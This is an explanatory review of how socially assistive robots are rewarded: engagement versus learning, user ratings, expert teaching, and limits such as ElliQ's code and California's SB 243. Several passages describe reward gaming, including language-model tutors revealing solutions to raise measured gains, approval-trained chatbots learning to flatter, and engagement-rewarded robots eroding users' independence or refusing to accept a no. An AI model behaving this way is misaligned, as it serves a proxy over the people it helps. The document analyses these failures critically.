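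They tested the robot over three months with 67 children aged four to six in the Boston area, all bilingual or still learning English. One group had the personalised robot for six to eight weekly sessions, another had the same robot with a fixed sequence of books, and a third had no robot. At the end, the children took a four-choice picture test on 25 unfamiliar words from the stories. Children without a robot got 75 per cent wrong, which is what guessing would produce. Children with the fixed sequence got 61 per cent wrong, and those with the personalised robot got 51 per cent wrong. The difference between the two robot groups, about two and a half words, was significant.

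This is the strongest result so far for a robot rewarded partly for learning, because a comparison group had the same robot and the test was separate from the reward. It is less clear that the reward produced the result. After eight sessions, the policy had not settled. The program had tried each combination of state and action fewer than four times on average, and it still chose partly at random. It also updated its record of each child's vocabulary and grammar after every retelling, and a hand-written rule that matched books to that record might have worked as well. No group had a robot rewarded only for learning, so it is unknown whether the engagement half of the reward helped.

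### How the weight decides

Park and colleagues' equal weights are one setting of a general formula, in which w is the weight on learning (L) and the rest goes to engagement (E):

$$R = wL + (1-w)E$$

In an invented example, a familiar story scores 75 for engagement and 10 for learning, while a demanding one scores 35 and 40. Rewarding engagement would favour the familiar story, whereas rewarding learning would favour the demanding one.

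| Weight on learning | Familiar story | Demanding story |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55.5 | 36.5 |
| 0.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 38 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |

The robot's choice of story changes when w, the weight on learning, is about 0.57. With equal weights it tells the familiar story, because the stories differ by 40 points in engagement and only 30 in learning. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee equal influence, which also depends on how much each score varies between strategies. Someone who values engagement only as a means to learning would set w at 1, unless a bored child is likely to stop coming. In that case it is worth giving up some learning now to keep the child engaged, but only as engaged as later learning requires, and no study here measured how much that is.

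An engagement term in the reward will often favour easier tasks, though not the very easiest. *Variants of active assist robotic therapy*, a paper on a robot for finger training after a stroke, cites an earlier trial in which patients reported more motivation when they succeeded 80 per cent of the time than when they succeeded 50 per cent. With a related home system, people persevered more at success rates of 80 to 90 per cent than at higher or lower rates.

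In *Emotion and Memory Model for Social Robots*, Ahmad, Gao and colleagues (2021) used the two rewards at different times, so they did not have to choose a weight. Their NAO robot played snakes and ladders with 24 children aged 10 to 12, once a week for four weeks, and taught them 24 words of an invented language. A bandit algorithm chose whether the robot's remarks were encouraging, competitive or neutral. During the game, the robot received a reward of 0.25 for each of four behaviours by the child: looking at the robot, smiling, speaking, and gesturing (a wave or a fist). In the vocabulary test afterwards, it received 1 if the child remembered a word and 0 otherwise.

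However, the robot taught the words during the game, when it received no reward for what the children learned. The test reward could shape only what the robot said during the test. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a correct answer might be due to encouragement from the week before, but a bandit assigns each reward only to its most recent choice. The program also pooled data from all the children, so it could not learn that one child liked encouragement and another liked competition.

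The children remembered between 4.6 and 5.7 of the six words in each session. In an earlier study at a different school, where the robot followed written rules, the range was 4.8 to 5.8. The new study had no control group, and the two schedules differed, but there is no sign here that the learned policy improved vocabulary. In the last session, the children looked at the robot for longer but remembered fewer words, so greater engagement did not always come with more learning.

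Another option is to let the program observe engagement without rewarding it. Li (2026), in *Reinforcement learning personalized instruction for psychological engagement self-regulated learning motivation and performance*, did this with learning software, without a robot, in a course on professional English for 200 adults. The program uses signs of engagement, along with past performance, to estimate how ready a learner is for the next task. The reward leaves engagement out:

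$$R = 0.40A + 0.25C + 0.20S + 0.15D$$

Here A is accuracy, C is completion, S is speed, and D is how well the difficulty suits the learner. After 16 sessions in late 2025, learners on the adaptive path had improved their English more than learners on a fixed path and reported more engagement. But the adaptive group had also spent longer on the tasks and received extra feedback and study prompts, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the reward. Li measured engagement only at the end, and the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the trial is some evidence that a program can leave engagement out of its reward without losing people's interest.

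### A test score is a proxy too

Correct answers are a proxy for learning, and a program can raise their number by setting easy questions. Li's formula can reward this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy task scores 0.95 for accuracy, 1 for completion, 0.9 for speed and 0 for difficulty, while a suitable task scores 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 1. The reward is 0.81 for the easy task and 0.775 for the suitable one. In the trial, however, learners on the adaptive path got harder tasks than the others did, perhaps because written rules limited which tasks the program could choose for each learner.

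A tutor can also raise a test score by giving away the answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) compared language models as maths tutors and found that the models whose students improved most also tended to reveal the solution. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to design a reward that would prevent this. Their tutor is a language model that communicates by text, and another language model plays the student. Before the conversation the program estimates the share of problems of a given kind that the student can solve, p₀. Afterwards it measures the share again, p₁, and the gain is

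$$\text{gain} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

A student who goes from 40 to 70 per cent has made half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. Unlike Kiwi's reward, this one doesn't reward the tutor for what the student could already do. To ensure that revealing the answer wouldn't help, Macina and colleagues tested the student on a new version of the problem and let it see only its own side of the conversation.

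A tutor trained with this reward alone still gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations. The student's gain was about the same whether it worked out the answer or copied it, so revealing the solution did not lower the tutor's reward. Macina and colleagues then replaced the reward with a penalty whenever a third language model judged that the tutor had revealed the solution or said something false. This cut the figure to 31 per cent in the same small model. Their largest tutor gave away the solution in 9 per cent of conversations, the same as before its training.

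Even the improved reward had side effects. The trained tutor stopped asking students to work on their own, presumably because the benefits of independent practice appear over many problems and the reward covered only one. It also rarely encouraged them. A simulated student does not get discouraged, so encouragement could not raise its score, but a six-year-old might well need encouragement.

A good reply to all this is that a narrow task makes such failures easier to find. Anyone can count how often a maths tutor reveals the solution. Clabaugh and colleagues and Park and colleagues could each check whether children had learned anything by giving them a test that was not part of the reward. Lindsey's museum visitors took no such test. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) adds that a robot confined to one domain can concentrate on what matters for its task, such as a child's progress or a patient's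 therapeutic needs.

The reply works only for failures that someone thinks to test for. For example, word tests would not reveal that a robot had made children less willing to read alone.

A narrow enough task may not need a learned policy. The finger-training robot follows a written rule that increases its help by one unit after each missed movement and reduces it by a quarter of a unit after each success. These changes cancel out when patients succeed 80 per cent of the time, which is the target in *Variants of active assist robotic therapy*. *HemiBot*, a robot coach for people who neglect one side of space, also adjusts difficulty by written rules. Its rules worked as intended in a technical test with 16 participants but have not yet been assessed with patients.

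### Companions and other robots with several purposes

No equivalent of a maths test exists for measuring whether a companion robot has done its job. Care homes use Paro, a robotic seal, to stimulate people with dementia, prompt memories, and reduce loneliness and depression. A reward covering all of these goals would need a weight for each, and loneliness and depression change too slowly to provide a reward after every exchange. A designer could reward only the parts of the job that have a clear result, such as whether someone takes their medication, but the robot would then get no reward for conversation for its own sake.

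*A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* (Yuan, Sadovnik and colleagues, 2021) looks at a part of companionship that seems easier to define. People with dementia often repeat the same question, which exhausts their carers. The robot always answers, and it can then ask its own question to distract the person and get them thinking. The program chooses how often to ask one (10, 40, 70 or 100 per cent of the time) and how difficult to make it, from 1 to 3. "Would you like some tea?" is easy, while asking what the person thinks of the tea is difficult.

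| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Relevant answer | 1 × difficulty |
| Irrelevant answer | 0.5 |
| No answer | −0.2 × difficulty |
| Robot asks nothing | 0 |

The program trained only on simulated users, whose response rates Yuan and colleagues assumed. One simulated user, with moderate dementia and medium engagement, gives a relevant answer to half of the questions of medium difficulty (level 2), an irrelevant answer to a quarter, and no answer to the rest. These questions earn an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.025, compared with about 0.67 for easy questions and 0.70 for difficult ones, so the program learned to always ask this user medium questions. If the user was less engaged, it switched to easier ones.

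This reward measures answers, which are another proxy. One of the main reasons for building the robot was to help the person repeat the question less often, but each simulated conversation starts with a repeated question and stops after one response, so the program never measures whether this happens.

When the simulated user had severe dementia, the program learned to ask only easy questions, and as few as possible. Even when highly engaged, this user gives a relevant answer to only 4 per cent of easy questions and an irrelevant answer to 8 per cent, so each question lowers the reward by about 0.1 points on average. Asking less might spare someone questions they cannot answer, but it might also leave alone someone who likes being spoken to but seldom replies. The reward does not distinguish between the two. The policy depends on the penalty for silence, which Yuan and colleagues set at 0.2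 for an easy question. If the penalty were 0.05, the same question would gain about 0.04 points, and the robot would ask one every time.

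## The case for rewards given by users and experts

A carer who knows someone with dementia can often tell whether that person would welcome another question, without setting a penalty for silence as Yuan and colleagues did. Some designers conclude that people's judgements are a better measure of an interaction than a sensor or a formula, and that robots should learn from those judgements.

Akalin and Loutfi distinguish between a person judging what the robot has just done and telling it what to do next. Users mostly do the first, by pressing a button or giving a rating. Experts, such as teachers or therapists, usually do the second.

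### A robot with two feedback buttons

In *Adaptive linguistic style for an assistive robotic health companion*, Ritschel, Seiderer and colleagues (2019) placed a Reeti robot in the homes of a woman aged 64 and a man aged 61 for a week each. The robot read out news and weather forecasts, played games, and recommended healthy habits such as drinking enough. When it spoke, two buttons lit up, one for a reward of +1 and the other for −1. If the user pressed neither within 30 seconds, the program learned nothing from that remark.

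Three separate bandits chose the robot's manner. One chose between a warm companion and a formal assistant when the robot gave information, and another between a friendly mentor and a gloating opponent during games. The third chose among eight ways of phrasing the same recommendation, from a direct command to a Socratic hint.

The woman gave 979 ratings and the man 532. She preferred direct commands and requests, while he preferred questions and indirect suggestions and rated requests lowest. No single phrasing would have suited them both. Two people are too few to show how common such differences are, but the ratings revealed theirs within a week.

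Ratings were less informative during the games, because the woman pressed the positive button almost every time. Akalin and Loutfi report that people who train robots typically reward more than they punish. As an invented example, suppose someone approves of 98 per cent of the mentor's remarks and 96 per cent of the opponent's. The average rewards are then 0.96 and 0.92, and even with 200 ratings of each, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

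The woman also consistently gave negative ratings after bad news headlines, although Ritschel and colleagues had asked both users to rate the wording and ignore the content. The bandit had no record of the headline, so her negative ratings counted against whichever manner the robot was using at the time.

### Combining ratings with behaviour

People's behaviour also shows what they like, and a robot can observe it without interrupting them. An experiment with Mini, a desktop robot designed to entertain older people and exercise their minds, compared ratings, behaviour and a combination of the two as rewards. A bandit algorithm learned which of 15 activities, such as showing landscapes or playing Spanish pop, each user preferred. The same method would work for choosing dialogue strategies, though this experiment applied it only to activities.

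One group rated every activity from 0 to 5. For a second group, the program calculated the reward from behaviour alone:

$$R_{\text{behaviour}} = 2S + 2C + T$$

S is 1 if the user chose the activity and 0 if the robot did. C is 1 if the user let the activity finish, and T is 1 if the activity lasted about as long as it did for other people. In the third group, the robot asked for a rating half the time and averaged that rating with the behaviour score; otherwise it used the behaviour score alone.

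The participants were 24 students in three groups of eight, who used the robot for at least five 20-minute sessions over four weeks. Beforehand, they rated all the activities in an online survey. The combined method came closest to these survey ratings, with a typical error of 0.77 points, compared with 1.36 for ratings alone and 1.66 for behaviour alone. Surprisingly, ratings alone did worse than the combination, even though the benchmark was itself a set of ratings. With such small groups, differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

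The behaviour score is flawed because a favourite activity earns 5 if the user picks it but only 3 if the robot does. If the user then rates the activity 5, averaging the rating with the behaviour score gives 4, which partly corrects the flaw. Users state directly what they like when they give ratings, and their behaviour provides some evidence when the robot does not ask.

Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine the two without averaging scores. Their program treats everything a person does as a choice that reveals a preference. If R(a) is how much the person values an action a, the probability of choosing it is

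$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

where the sum covers all the available actions and β describes how reliably people act on their preferences. If one action is worth one point more than another, people choose it 2.7 times as often when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 10. The program treats a press of the approval button as evidence that the robot's last action was better than the alternatives. It treats the person's own actions in the same way, and then searches for the preferences that make all these choices most likely. Someone who never presses a button therefore still teaches the robot something. Combining the two kinds of evidence improved the estimates in simulation, and tests with real people showed a similar trend, but the task was making pizzas together rather than conversation.

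### How an expert teaches a robot

*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, describes a test with schoolchildren of a teaching procedure called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). At first the robot does nothing on its own. A teacher watches it with a child and picks its actions on a tablet, marking which features of the situation matter for each action. The program stores every choice as an example with a reward of +1.

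Twice a second, the program compares the current situation with its stored examples and finds the closest one for each action. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert*, who later used the procedure for a running coach, estimate the value of an action as

$$\hat{r}(a) = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2\Big)\, r$$

Here x′ is the current situation, described by n numbers between 0 and 1. The closest stored situation for action a is x, and r is its stored reward. The bracketed term measures similarity and equals 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the closest example of encouraging the child has a similarity of 0.9 and a reward of +1, while the closest example of congratulating the child has a similarity of 0.95 and a reward of −1. The estimates are 0.9 and −0.95, so the program favours encouragement.

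If the best estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot proposes the corresponding action on the teacher's tablet. If the teacher cancels it, the program stores the example with a reward of −1. If the teacher approves it or lets a short delay pass, the robot acts, and in Senft and colleagues' version the program stores a reward of +1. The robot can therefore learn that an action is bad without trying it on a child.

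### A classroom tutor that learned in three hours

In Senft and colleagues' study, children played a game in which they had to keep ten animals alive by working out what each one ate. A Nao robot could give hints, encourage or congratulate them, or remind them of the rules. The program represented each situation with 210 numbers and had 655 possible actions, far too many to learn by trial and error with a few dozen children. The robot's teacher was a psychology doctoral student who did not know the study's hypotheses and later became a co-author.

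The study involved 75 children aged 8 to 10, in three groups of 25. In the first group, the robot gave only the initial instructions. In the second, the student taught the robot while it interacted with the children, which took a little over three hours. In the third, the trained robot acted without the student's help. It timed each kind of remark much as its teacher had, but used some kinds more often and others less.

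The children found more of the correct pairs of animals and food during the game with either active robot than with the passive one. Senft's (2018) thesis, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, puts the improvement in measures of play at 10 to 30 per cent. But the children did not learn more. On a test of what each animal eats, they made 12 per cent of the possible improvement with the passive robot, 11 per cent with the supervised one and 14 per cent with the trained one. The data were about seven times as likely if the robot's behaviour made no difference as if it did. The trained robot had successfully copied teaching that had no measurable effect on learning in this experiment, though each child played only four short rounds and a longer course might have given a different result.

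Senft and colleagues expected the teacher to intervene less as the robot improved, but the numbers of approved, cancelled and teacher-initiated actions stayed roughly constant. The robot made suggestions too often for her to consider each one properly. She wrote in her diary that teaching felt easier with practice, but that she still tended to reject valid suggestions. The program stores cancelled suggestions as bad ones, so it mislabels those that were valid.

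### A running coach taught by a fitness instructor

Winkle and colleagues placed a Pepper robot beside a treadmill in a university gym to coach people through Couch to 5km, a British health service programme that builds up to a 30-minute run over nine weeks. A fitness instructor helped design the robot during 12.5 hours of meetings, then taught it while it coached ten people, nine of whom finished the study.

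The robot chose an action, such as praising the runner or giving the remaining time, and a style, which could be positive, challenging or sympathetic. Its inputs included the runner's heart rate, speed, progress through the programme and personality scores. Winkle and colleagues also included facial expressions at first, but dropped them because the camera tracking failed as people ran faster. The program stored a reward of +1 when the instructor approved a suggestion and 0 when he let it pass without responding.

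The same instructor helped write a set of rules for a second version of the coach. He left out jokes and instructions to speed up because he could not state when they would be appropriate. A badly timed joke could spoil a session, and telling an exhausted runner to speed up could be dangerous. While teaching, he could judge each case as it arose. Professionals often know what to do without being able to write it down as a rule or a reward, which is probably the best argument for expert teaching.

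By the end of the 11-week study, the robot had led 28 sessions on its own. Its mix of actions closely resembled the one it had used under supervision. It also behaved differently towards two runners who the instructor thought needed different support, whereas the written rules produced almost identical behaviour towards both. Some runners said its feedback had become more helpful. Winkle and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and did not report whether the taught robot improved anyone's fitness more than the rules did.

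The robot did not learn when to speak. It made a suggestion every time it received new information, which was twice a second, so Winkle and colleagues had to limit it to one every 30 seconds for the unsupervised sessions. They suggest that one cause was that the program could not represent doing nothing as a choice. It stored what the instructor did but not the many moments when he deliberately kept quiet. This is a serious gap in a robot meant to leave people alone at the right times, though designers could address it by making silence one of the actions.

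### Expert corrections with a formula for the reward

Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, let a supervisor correct the robot but kept a numerical reward. Their QTrobot reads out sequences of three, five or seven emotion words, which the user must repeat by tapping pictures. It chooses the length of the next sequence and whether to give encouraging or challenging feedback. The main reward they used with a supervisor was

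$$R = \begin{cases} 2L + \beta E & \text{if the user repeats the sequence correctly} \\ -1 + \beta E & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where L is the difficulty from 1 to 3, E is engagement from −1 to 1, and β, usually 3, is the weight on engagement. Before each action, the supervisor can replace the robot's choice with a better one. Q-learning then updates the table according to the reward that follows.

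In this design, the supervisor chooses what the robot tries, but the robot still learns its preferences from the reward formula. Suppose a therapist often chooses three-word sequences to restore a tired patient's confidence. If the patient always gets these right and gets five-word sequences right 80 per cent of the time, the average rewards are 2 and 3 respectively, leaving engagement aside. Once the therapist stops intervening, the robot will tend to choose five-word sequences. However, a careless supervisor does less damage than in SPARC, because an action the supervisor fails to cancel earns only the reward set by the formula, whereas in SPARC it may count as approved.

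Stolarz and colleagues recorded 20 adults playing the game and built two simulated users from the data, one more engaged than the other. A reward for engagement alone produced the worst game scores. A reward for performance and engagement together helped most with the less engaged user. Guidance from a simulated supervisor who made no mistakes brought the robot close to its best performance almost immediately. When the supervisor chose at random 10 or 20 per cent of the time, learning was less stable, and the robot did not reliably stop needing corrections.

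The researchers then tested three versions of the robot with six adults: one that chose its actions at random, one trained in simulation, and one that learned from a supervisor for three sessions before playing a fourth alone. All six people scored higher in the fourth session than in the first, two of them only slightly. But by then they had had more practice, and each of the other versions got only one session. The supervisor did not make significantly fewer corrections as the sessions went on. The study shows that the method can run with real people, but not that it helps them, and none of the participants was a patient.

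The engagement sensor was a problem here too, because it counted some people as disengaged when they closed their eyes to concentrate on the words. A therapist in the room would probably have understood why they did this.

### What changes when the robot imitates

Senft and colleagues wanted the robot to reproduce what its teacher did, not to find the best possible way to tutor, and this removes much of the incentive to prolong an interaction. Unlike MuMMER's robot, a robot taught with SPARC looks for the most similar situation in its memory rather than adding up future rewards, so it has no total to increase by keeping a child at the game.

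Imitation also removes the need to choose a weight for learning against engagement, because the expert weighs them case by case. But the robot copies the expert's decisions and may not have access to the reasons for them. The fitness instructor may go easy on a runner because she has slept badly, but the program records her speed and heart rate, not her sleep. It may then go easy on other runners with similar readings.

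The robot also learns its teacher's aims, so an expert who thinks a good session is one in which people keep talking will teach it to keep them talking. Because the program learns only from examples, it cannot discover that a different approach would work better. The robot tutor trained this way was about as good as its teacher, but Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written or even a random policy might have done no worse.

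### Objections to ratings and expert teaching

People tend to give higher ratings to what is pleasant. A runner may mark a coach down for telling them to push harder, and training on user approval can likewise teach a chatbot to flatter. The best solution is to let users decide only matters on which their taste should count. In Ritschel and colleagues' study, for example, users could change how the robot told them to drink more water but not whether it did. This is harder when the choice is between encouraging someone and leaving them alone, because manner and substance are then the same thing.

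Ratings can also make a robot repetitive. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) had 250 people rate videos of a Pepper robot whose gestures came from a language model. The researchers collected 1,000 evaluations in each of five rounds and used them to adjust the model between rounds. Ratings rose significantly, but after people criticised unnecessary arm movements, the model largely stopped moving the robot's arms. By the last round it was reusing many of its earlier gestures. People had rated each gesture separately, so the ratings did little to reward variety. A robot that learned jokes this way might similarly repeat a few that everybody likes on first hearing.

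Another objection is that ratings are sparse. The two people in Ritschel and colleagues' study gave about 140 and 76 ratings a day, but they were volunteers who had the robot for only a week. Akalin and Loutfi note that people give less feedback as training goes on, because they get bored or tired. Candon and colleagues consider continuous feedback impractical for someone busy with a task, and warn that asking for it can frustrate people. Mini's designers dealt with this by asking only half the time, and a bandit with few options does not need many answers. Passers-by can rate a single conversation, as in a shopping-centre trial that included a rating among its rewards, but it is hard to tell from one rating which remark earned it.

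Some people cannot give reliable ratings. A small child may press a button because it lights up, and someone with severe dementia may not connect pressing it with what the robot just said. Inferring rewards from behaviour instead brings back the problem of interpreting closed eyes or silence. Expert teaching is a better answer, since the children in Senft and colleagues' study never had to rate anything. But the expert must judge on behalf of someone who cannot easily object. None of these studies tested expert teaching with people with dementia.

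Training by experts also takes a lot of their time. Winkle reports in her thesis that the instructor trained the robot running coach, which served ten people, over 151 sessions, or about 75 hours if each session lasted half an hour. This time is easier to justify if many people can use the result. The classroom tutor needed only about three hours of teaching before it worked with 25 new children. It is unclear how well such a policy would transfer to another school or gym.

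Finally, experts may disagree, and in both SPARC studies a single person taught the robot. If one teacher approved a joke and another cancelled it in nearly the same situation, the program would follow whichever example was closer to the current situation. Senft and colleagues consider it an advantage that different teachers could train different robots to suit their own methods. Each robot would then be consistent, but the kind of help a child received would depend on who had trained the robot.

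## The case for limits on what the robot may optimise

Every reward described so far omits something, and a learning program gets no reward for protecting what is omitted. One response is to accept that no single score captures what is good for a person, and to rule out some strategies and cap others, however much reward they would earn.

Setting a limit takes much less information than designing a reward. Designers can cap how often a robot starts a conversation, or forbid it from selling things, without measuring wellbeing. But limits only rule strategies out, so the robot still needs a reward or a written policy to choose among the rest.

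### The code for ElliQ

ElliQ is a companion robot for older people who live alone. It looks like a faceless desk lamp beside a touch screen, and it starts conversations on its own. The founder of Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, drafted ethical principles in 2016, before the product existed, and the company has since developed them into a public code.

The current version, in Intuition Robotics' *Building responsible AI*, dates from May 2026. It limits how often ElliQ may approach the user each day and requires the robot to promote contact with other people, for example by suggesting a phone call. It also forbids the company from exploiting the relationship to sell more products or services.

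The code gives no number for the daily limit and does not define what counts as an approach. According to The Robot Report, ElliQ can turn to the user and start talking, or it can do something less intrusive, such as switching on a light. The limit is much stricter if switching on a light counts as an approach.

The code also covers only the conversations that the robot starts. Users can talk to ElliQ as often and for as long as they like. Intuition Robotics advertises more than 55 interactions per user per day, compared with 6.3 for ChatGPT, and says that 97 per cent of users are still active after 30 days. Heavy use does not breach the code, especially if users start most of the conversations, but the company presents it as an achievement.

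That fits poorly with how Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) read the code in *Building a companion*. They take the daily limit to imply that it is wrong to put interaction with a robot above interaction with people, in marketing as well as in measurement. They also recommend that companion robots limit the time people spend with them, which goes further than the code.

Two of the paper's seven authors are Intuition Robotics' chief executive and its product lead. The paper analyses the company's documents, not the robot's conversations, so it is good evidence of the company's intentions but doesn't show that the limits work. It also notes that long-term data on older people's use of AI tools do not yet exist. An independent test would need a log of ElliQ's approaches to users and a comparison of how often users see or call other people with and without its prompts. The company's loneliness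 figures cannot replace such a test, because they do not separate the effect of the limits from the effect of having the robot.

### When a loss of independence looks like success

According to *Responsible Personalisation*, robots that adapt to a person can gradually erode that person's autonomy by anticipating needs, simplifying tasks and saving effort. The paper argues that these behaviours tend to count as success on measures of engagement, compliance or efficiency, which is a reason not to rely on the reward to reveal harm.

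Suppose a woman remembers her tablets unaided on nine mornings out of ten. A robot starts reminding her every morning and receives a reward whenever she answers. After some months she waits for the reminder, and without it she would remember on only five mornings out of ten. She now answers the robot more reliably, so its reward has risen even though she has become worse at remembering on her own. Nobody would notice this decline until the robot broke or the company withdrew it. *Responsible Personalisation* therefore recommends that researchers measure people's skills and confidence over time, as well as how well they do with the robot's help.

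The paper makes a stronger claim about manipulation, which is influence that exploits a person's thinking or feelings to serve someone else's ends. It argues that a robot that optimises for engagement pursues the outcome through which manipulation works, so the measure may itself be the risk. This seems too strong for a museum guide whose visitors came wanting to be interested. The paper itself says influence can be acceptable if it serves the person's goals, is transparent and leaves room to refuse. A more accurate criticism is that an engagement reward does not measure whether any of these conditions holds.

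The paper recommends several limits on what the robot may optimise. Designers should restrict emotional appeals and persuasive guidance unless users or the people responsible for them explicitly allow it. A human should approve proactive behaviour that might reduce someone's independence, such as unnecessary reminders, and users should be able to pause, reset or override the robot. The paper applies these limits to a robot that runs memory exercises for older people with mild cognitive impairment. The robot would adapt only the difficulty, reminders and encouragement, and would avoid emotional persuasion. Therapists could review its decisions, and users could choose a different exercise.

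The recommendations come from existing research and from workshops that included debates among sixteen experts. They are reasonable, but the paper includes no test of them on a robot.

### Motivating without deciding

People in care homes have views on where such limits should lie. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home, and held two group discussions. The 23 participants considered a robot that would find residents, remind them of a therapy appointment and walk with them to the therapy room.

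The groups disagreed about what the robot should do when a resident says no. Everyone except the residents wanted it to try to motivate the person before giving up. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." All the groups agreed that the resident should make the final decision, even though the therapy might do that person good.

A reward for attendance would not teach the robot to accept a refusal. Suppose that a reluctant resident has a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) of agreeing each time the robot asks again. Asking twice more persuades 36 per cent of such residents, and asking ten times more persuades 89 per cent. If there is no penalty for asking, the robot gets the most reward by never accepting a refusal. A cap on the number of attempts gives up some attendance so that the robot eventually accepts a resident's refusal.

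Deciding what the cap should be is harder. A therapist told Zhong and Schmiedel that staff try to motivate residents at least twice, and that adding two more sentences is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes hopeless. The therapist doubted that a robot could tell the difference. A fixed cap of two attempts would be cruder than what good staff do, but better than no cap.

Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, but one caregiver said that safety has to come before autonomy for people who cannot judge the danger. Residents also wanted a say in which of the robot's services they would use. One did not want to interact with it every day, and another wanted it to check whether they were in the mood to talk. These views may not be typical, because only five residents took part, all from one home, and the service they discussed did not yet exist.

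### How a learner can respect a limit

A designer can add a limit to the learning problem by giving the program a second number to track, called a cost. Like the reward, the cost arrives after each action. For a companion robot it could be 1 whenever the robot starts a conversation and 0 otherwise. If G is the total reward, K the total cost and d the ceiling, the problem is to find the policy π that satisfies

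$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[K] \le d$$

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over many days under that policy. The robot should earn as much reward as it can while starting no more than d conversations a day on average. This is a constrained Markov decision process.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only one number. The usual solution is to combine the two in a formula called the Lagrangian:

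$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[K] - d\big)$$

Here λ, which cannot be negative, works as a price on each conversation that the robot starts. The program alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, and then it adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{K} - d)\big)$$

K̄ is the average cost under the current policy, and η sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises when the robot exceeds the ceiling, making it less rewarding to start a conversation, and falls, possibly to zero, when the robot stays below it.

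In an invented example, a robot has ten chances a day to start a conversation with Anna. The best moment would earn 10 points of engagement, the next best 9, and so on down to 1. With no limit, the robot takes all ten because each earns something. With a ceiling of four, each conversation carries a penalty that starts at 0 and rises by η, here 0.7, times the number of conversations over the ceiling. The robot is six over, so the penalty rises to 4.2. Only six moments are worth more than that, so the robot is still two over. The penalty rises to 5.6, which leaves five conversations, and then to 6.3, by which point the robot has learned to approach Anna only at the four moments when she is most responsive.

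Several of the systems above subtract a penalty from the reward, which uses the same formula but keeps the penalty fixed. For Anna, a fixed penalty of 6.5 per conversation would also leave four conversations. Suppose another user, Ben, is lonelier and responds twice as strongly, so that his moments are worth 20, 18, 16 and so on down to 2. The fixed penalty would allow him seven conversations, while a ceiling would raise the penalty to 12.6 and keep the number at four. A third method is to remove the action from the robot's options.

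| Method | Conversations started with Anna | With Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement reward only | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed penalty of 6.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Ceiling of four | 4 | 4 |
| Action removed | 0 | 0 |

A penalty suits behaviour that is acceptable if the benefit is large enough, and a ceiling suits behaviour that becomes harmful beyond a certain amount. Removing the action suits anything the robot should never do, such as selling. A large enough penalty has much the same effect, as it did for Galland and colleagues' museum guide.

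The ceiling holds only on average, so the robot could start eight conversations on Monday and none on Tuesday. The penalty that enforces it also takes time to adjust, and a robot that learned in someone's home would exceed the limit until the penalty settled. A simple counter that blocks the fifth conversation of the day avoids both problems. Winkle and colleagues similarly limited their running coach to one remark every 30 seconds. A robot with a counter can learn to save its approaches for the best moments, but only if its state includes how many are left.

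The quantity being limited is also a proxy. A robot that may start only four conversations, but earns points for every turn, can earn more points by making each conversation as long as possible. Limiting the total number of turns as well would fix this, but it would also cut off conversations the user was enjoying.

Removing an action is easy when the robot chooses from eight options, but much harder when a language model writes its sentences. A robot with no "sell something" action can still mention a product while chatting, so developers also check the wording. The Robot Report describes a layer in ElliQ's software that intercepts medical advice and gives scripted responses in a mental health crisis. Such a filter can only catch problems its designers have thought of.

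### What the law limits

Legislators have also begun to set limits, mostly aimed at chatbots. For *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach wellbeing. Some participants worried that users would become inappropriately attached to the robots. The paper notes that an international safety standard for personal care robots does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. It also cites earlier work that found a regulatory gap for robots in private homes.

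California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, partly fills that gap. It has been in force since January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The enacted text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition does not require a screen, so it can cover a physical robot, and it probably covers ElliQ. It would not cover a robot used only for customer service, or a voice assistant that forms no relationship and is unlikely to stir emotions.

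The law requires operators to tell users that the system is not human if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. For users known to be minors, it also requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. It does not address the objective on which a system is trained. An earlier version, as described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". A company could hardly have complied with that clause while rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations, but the final law omits it.

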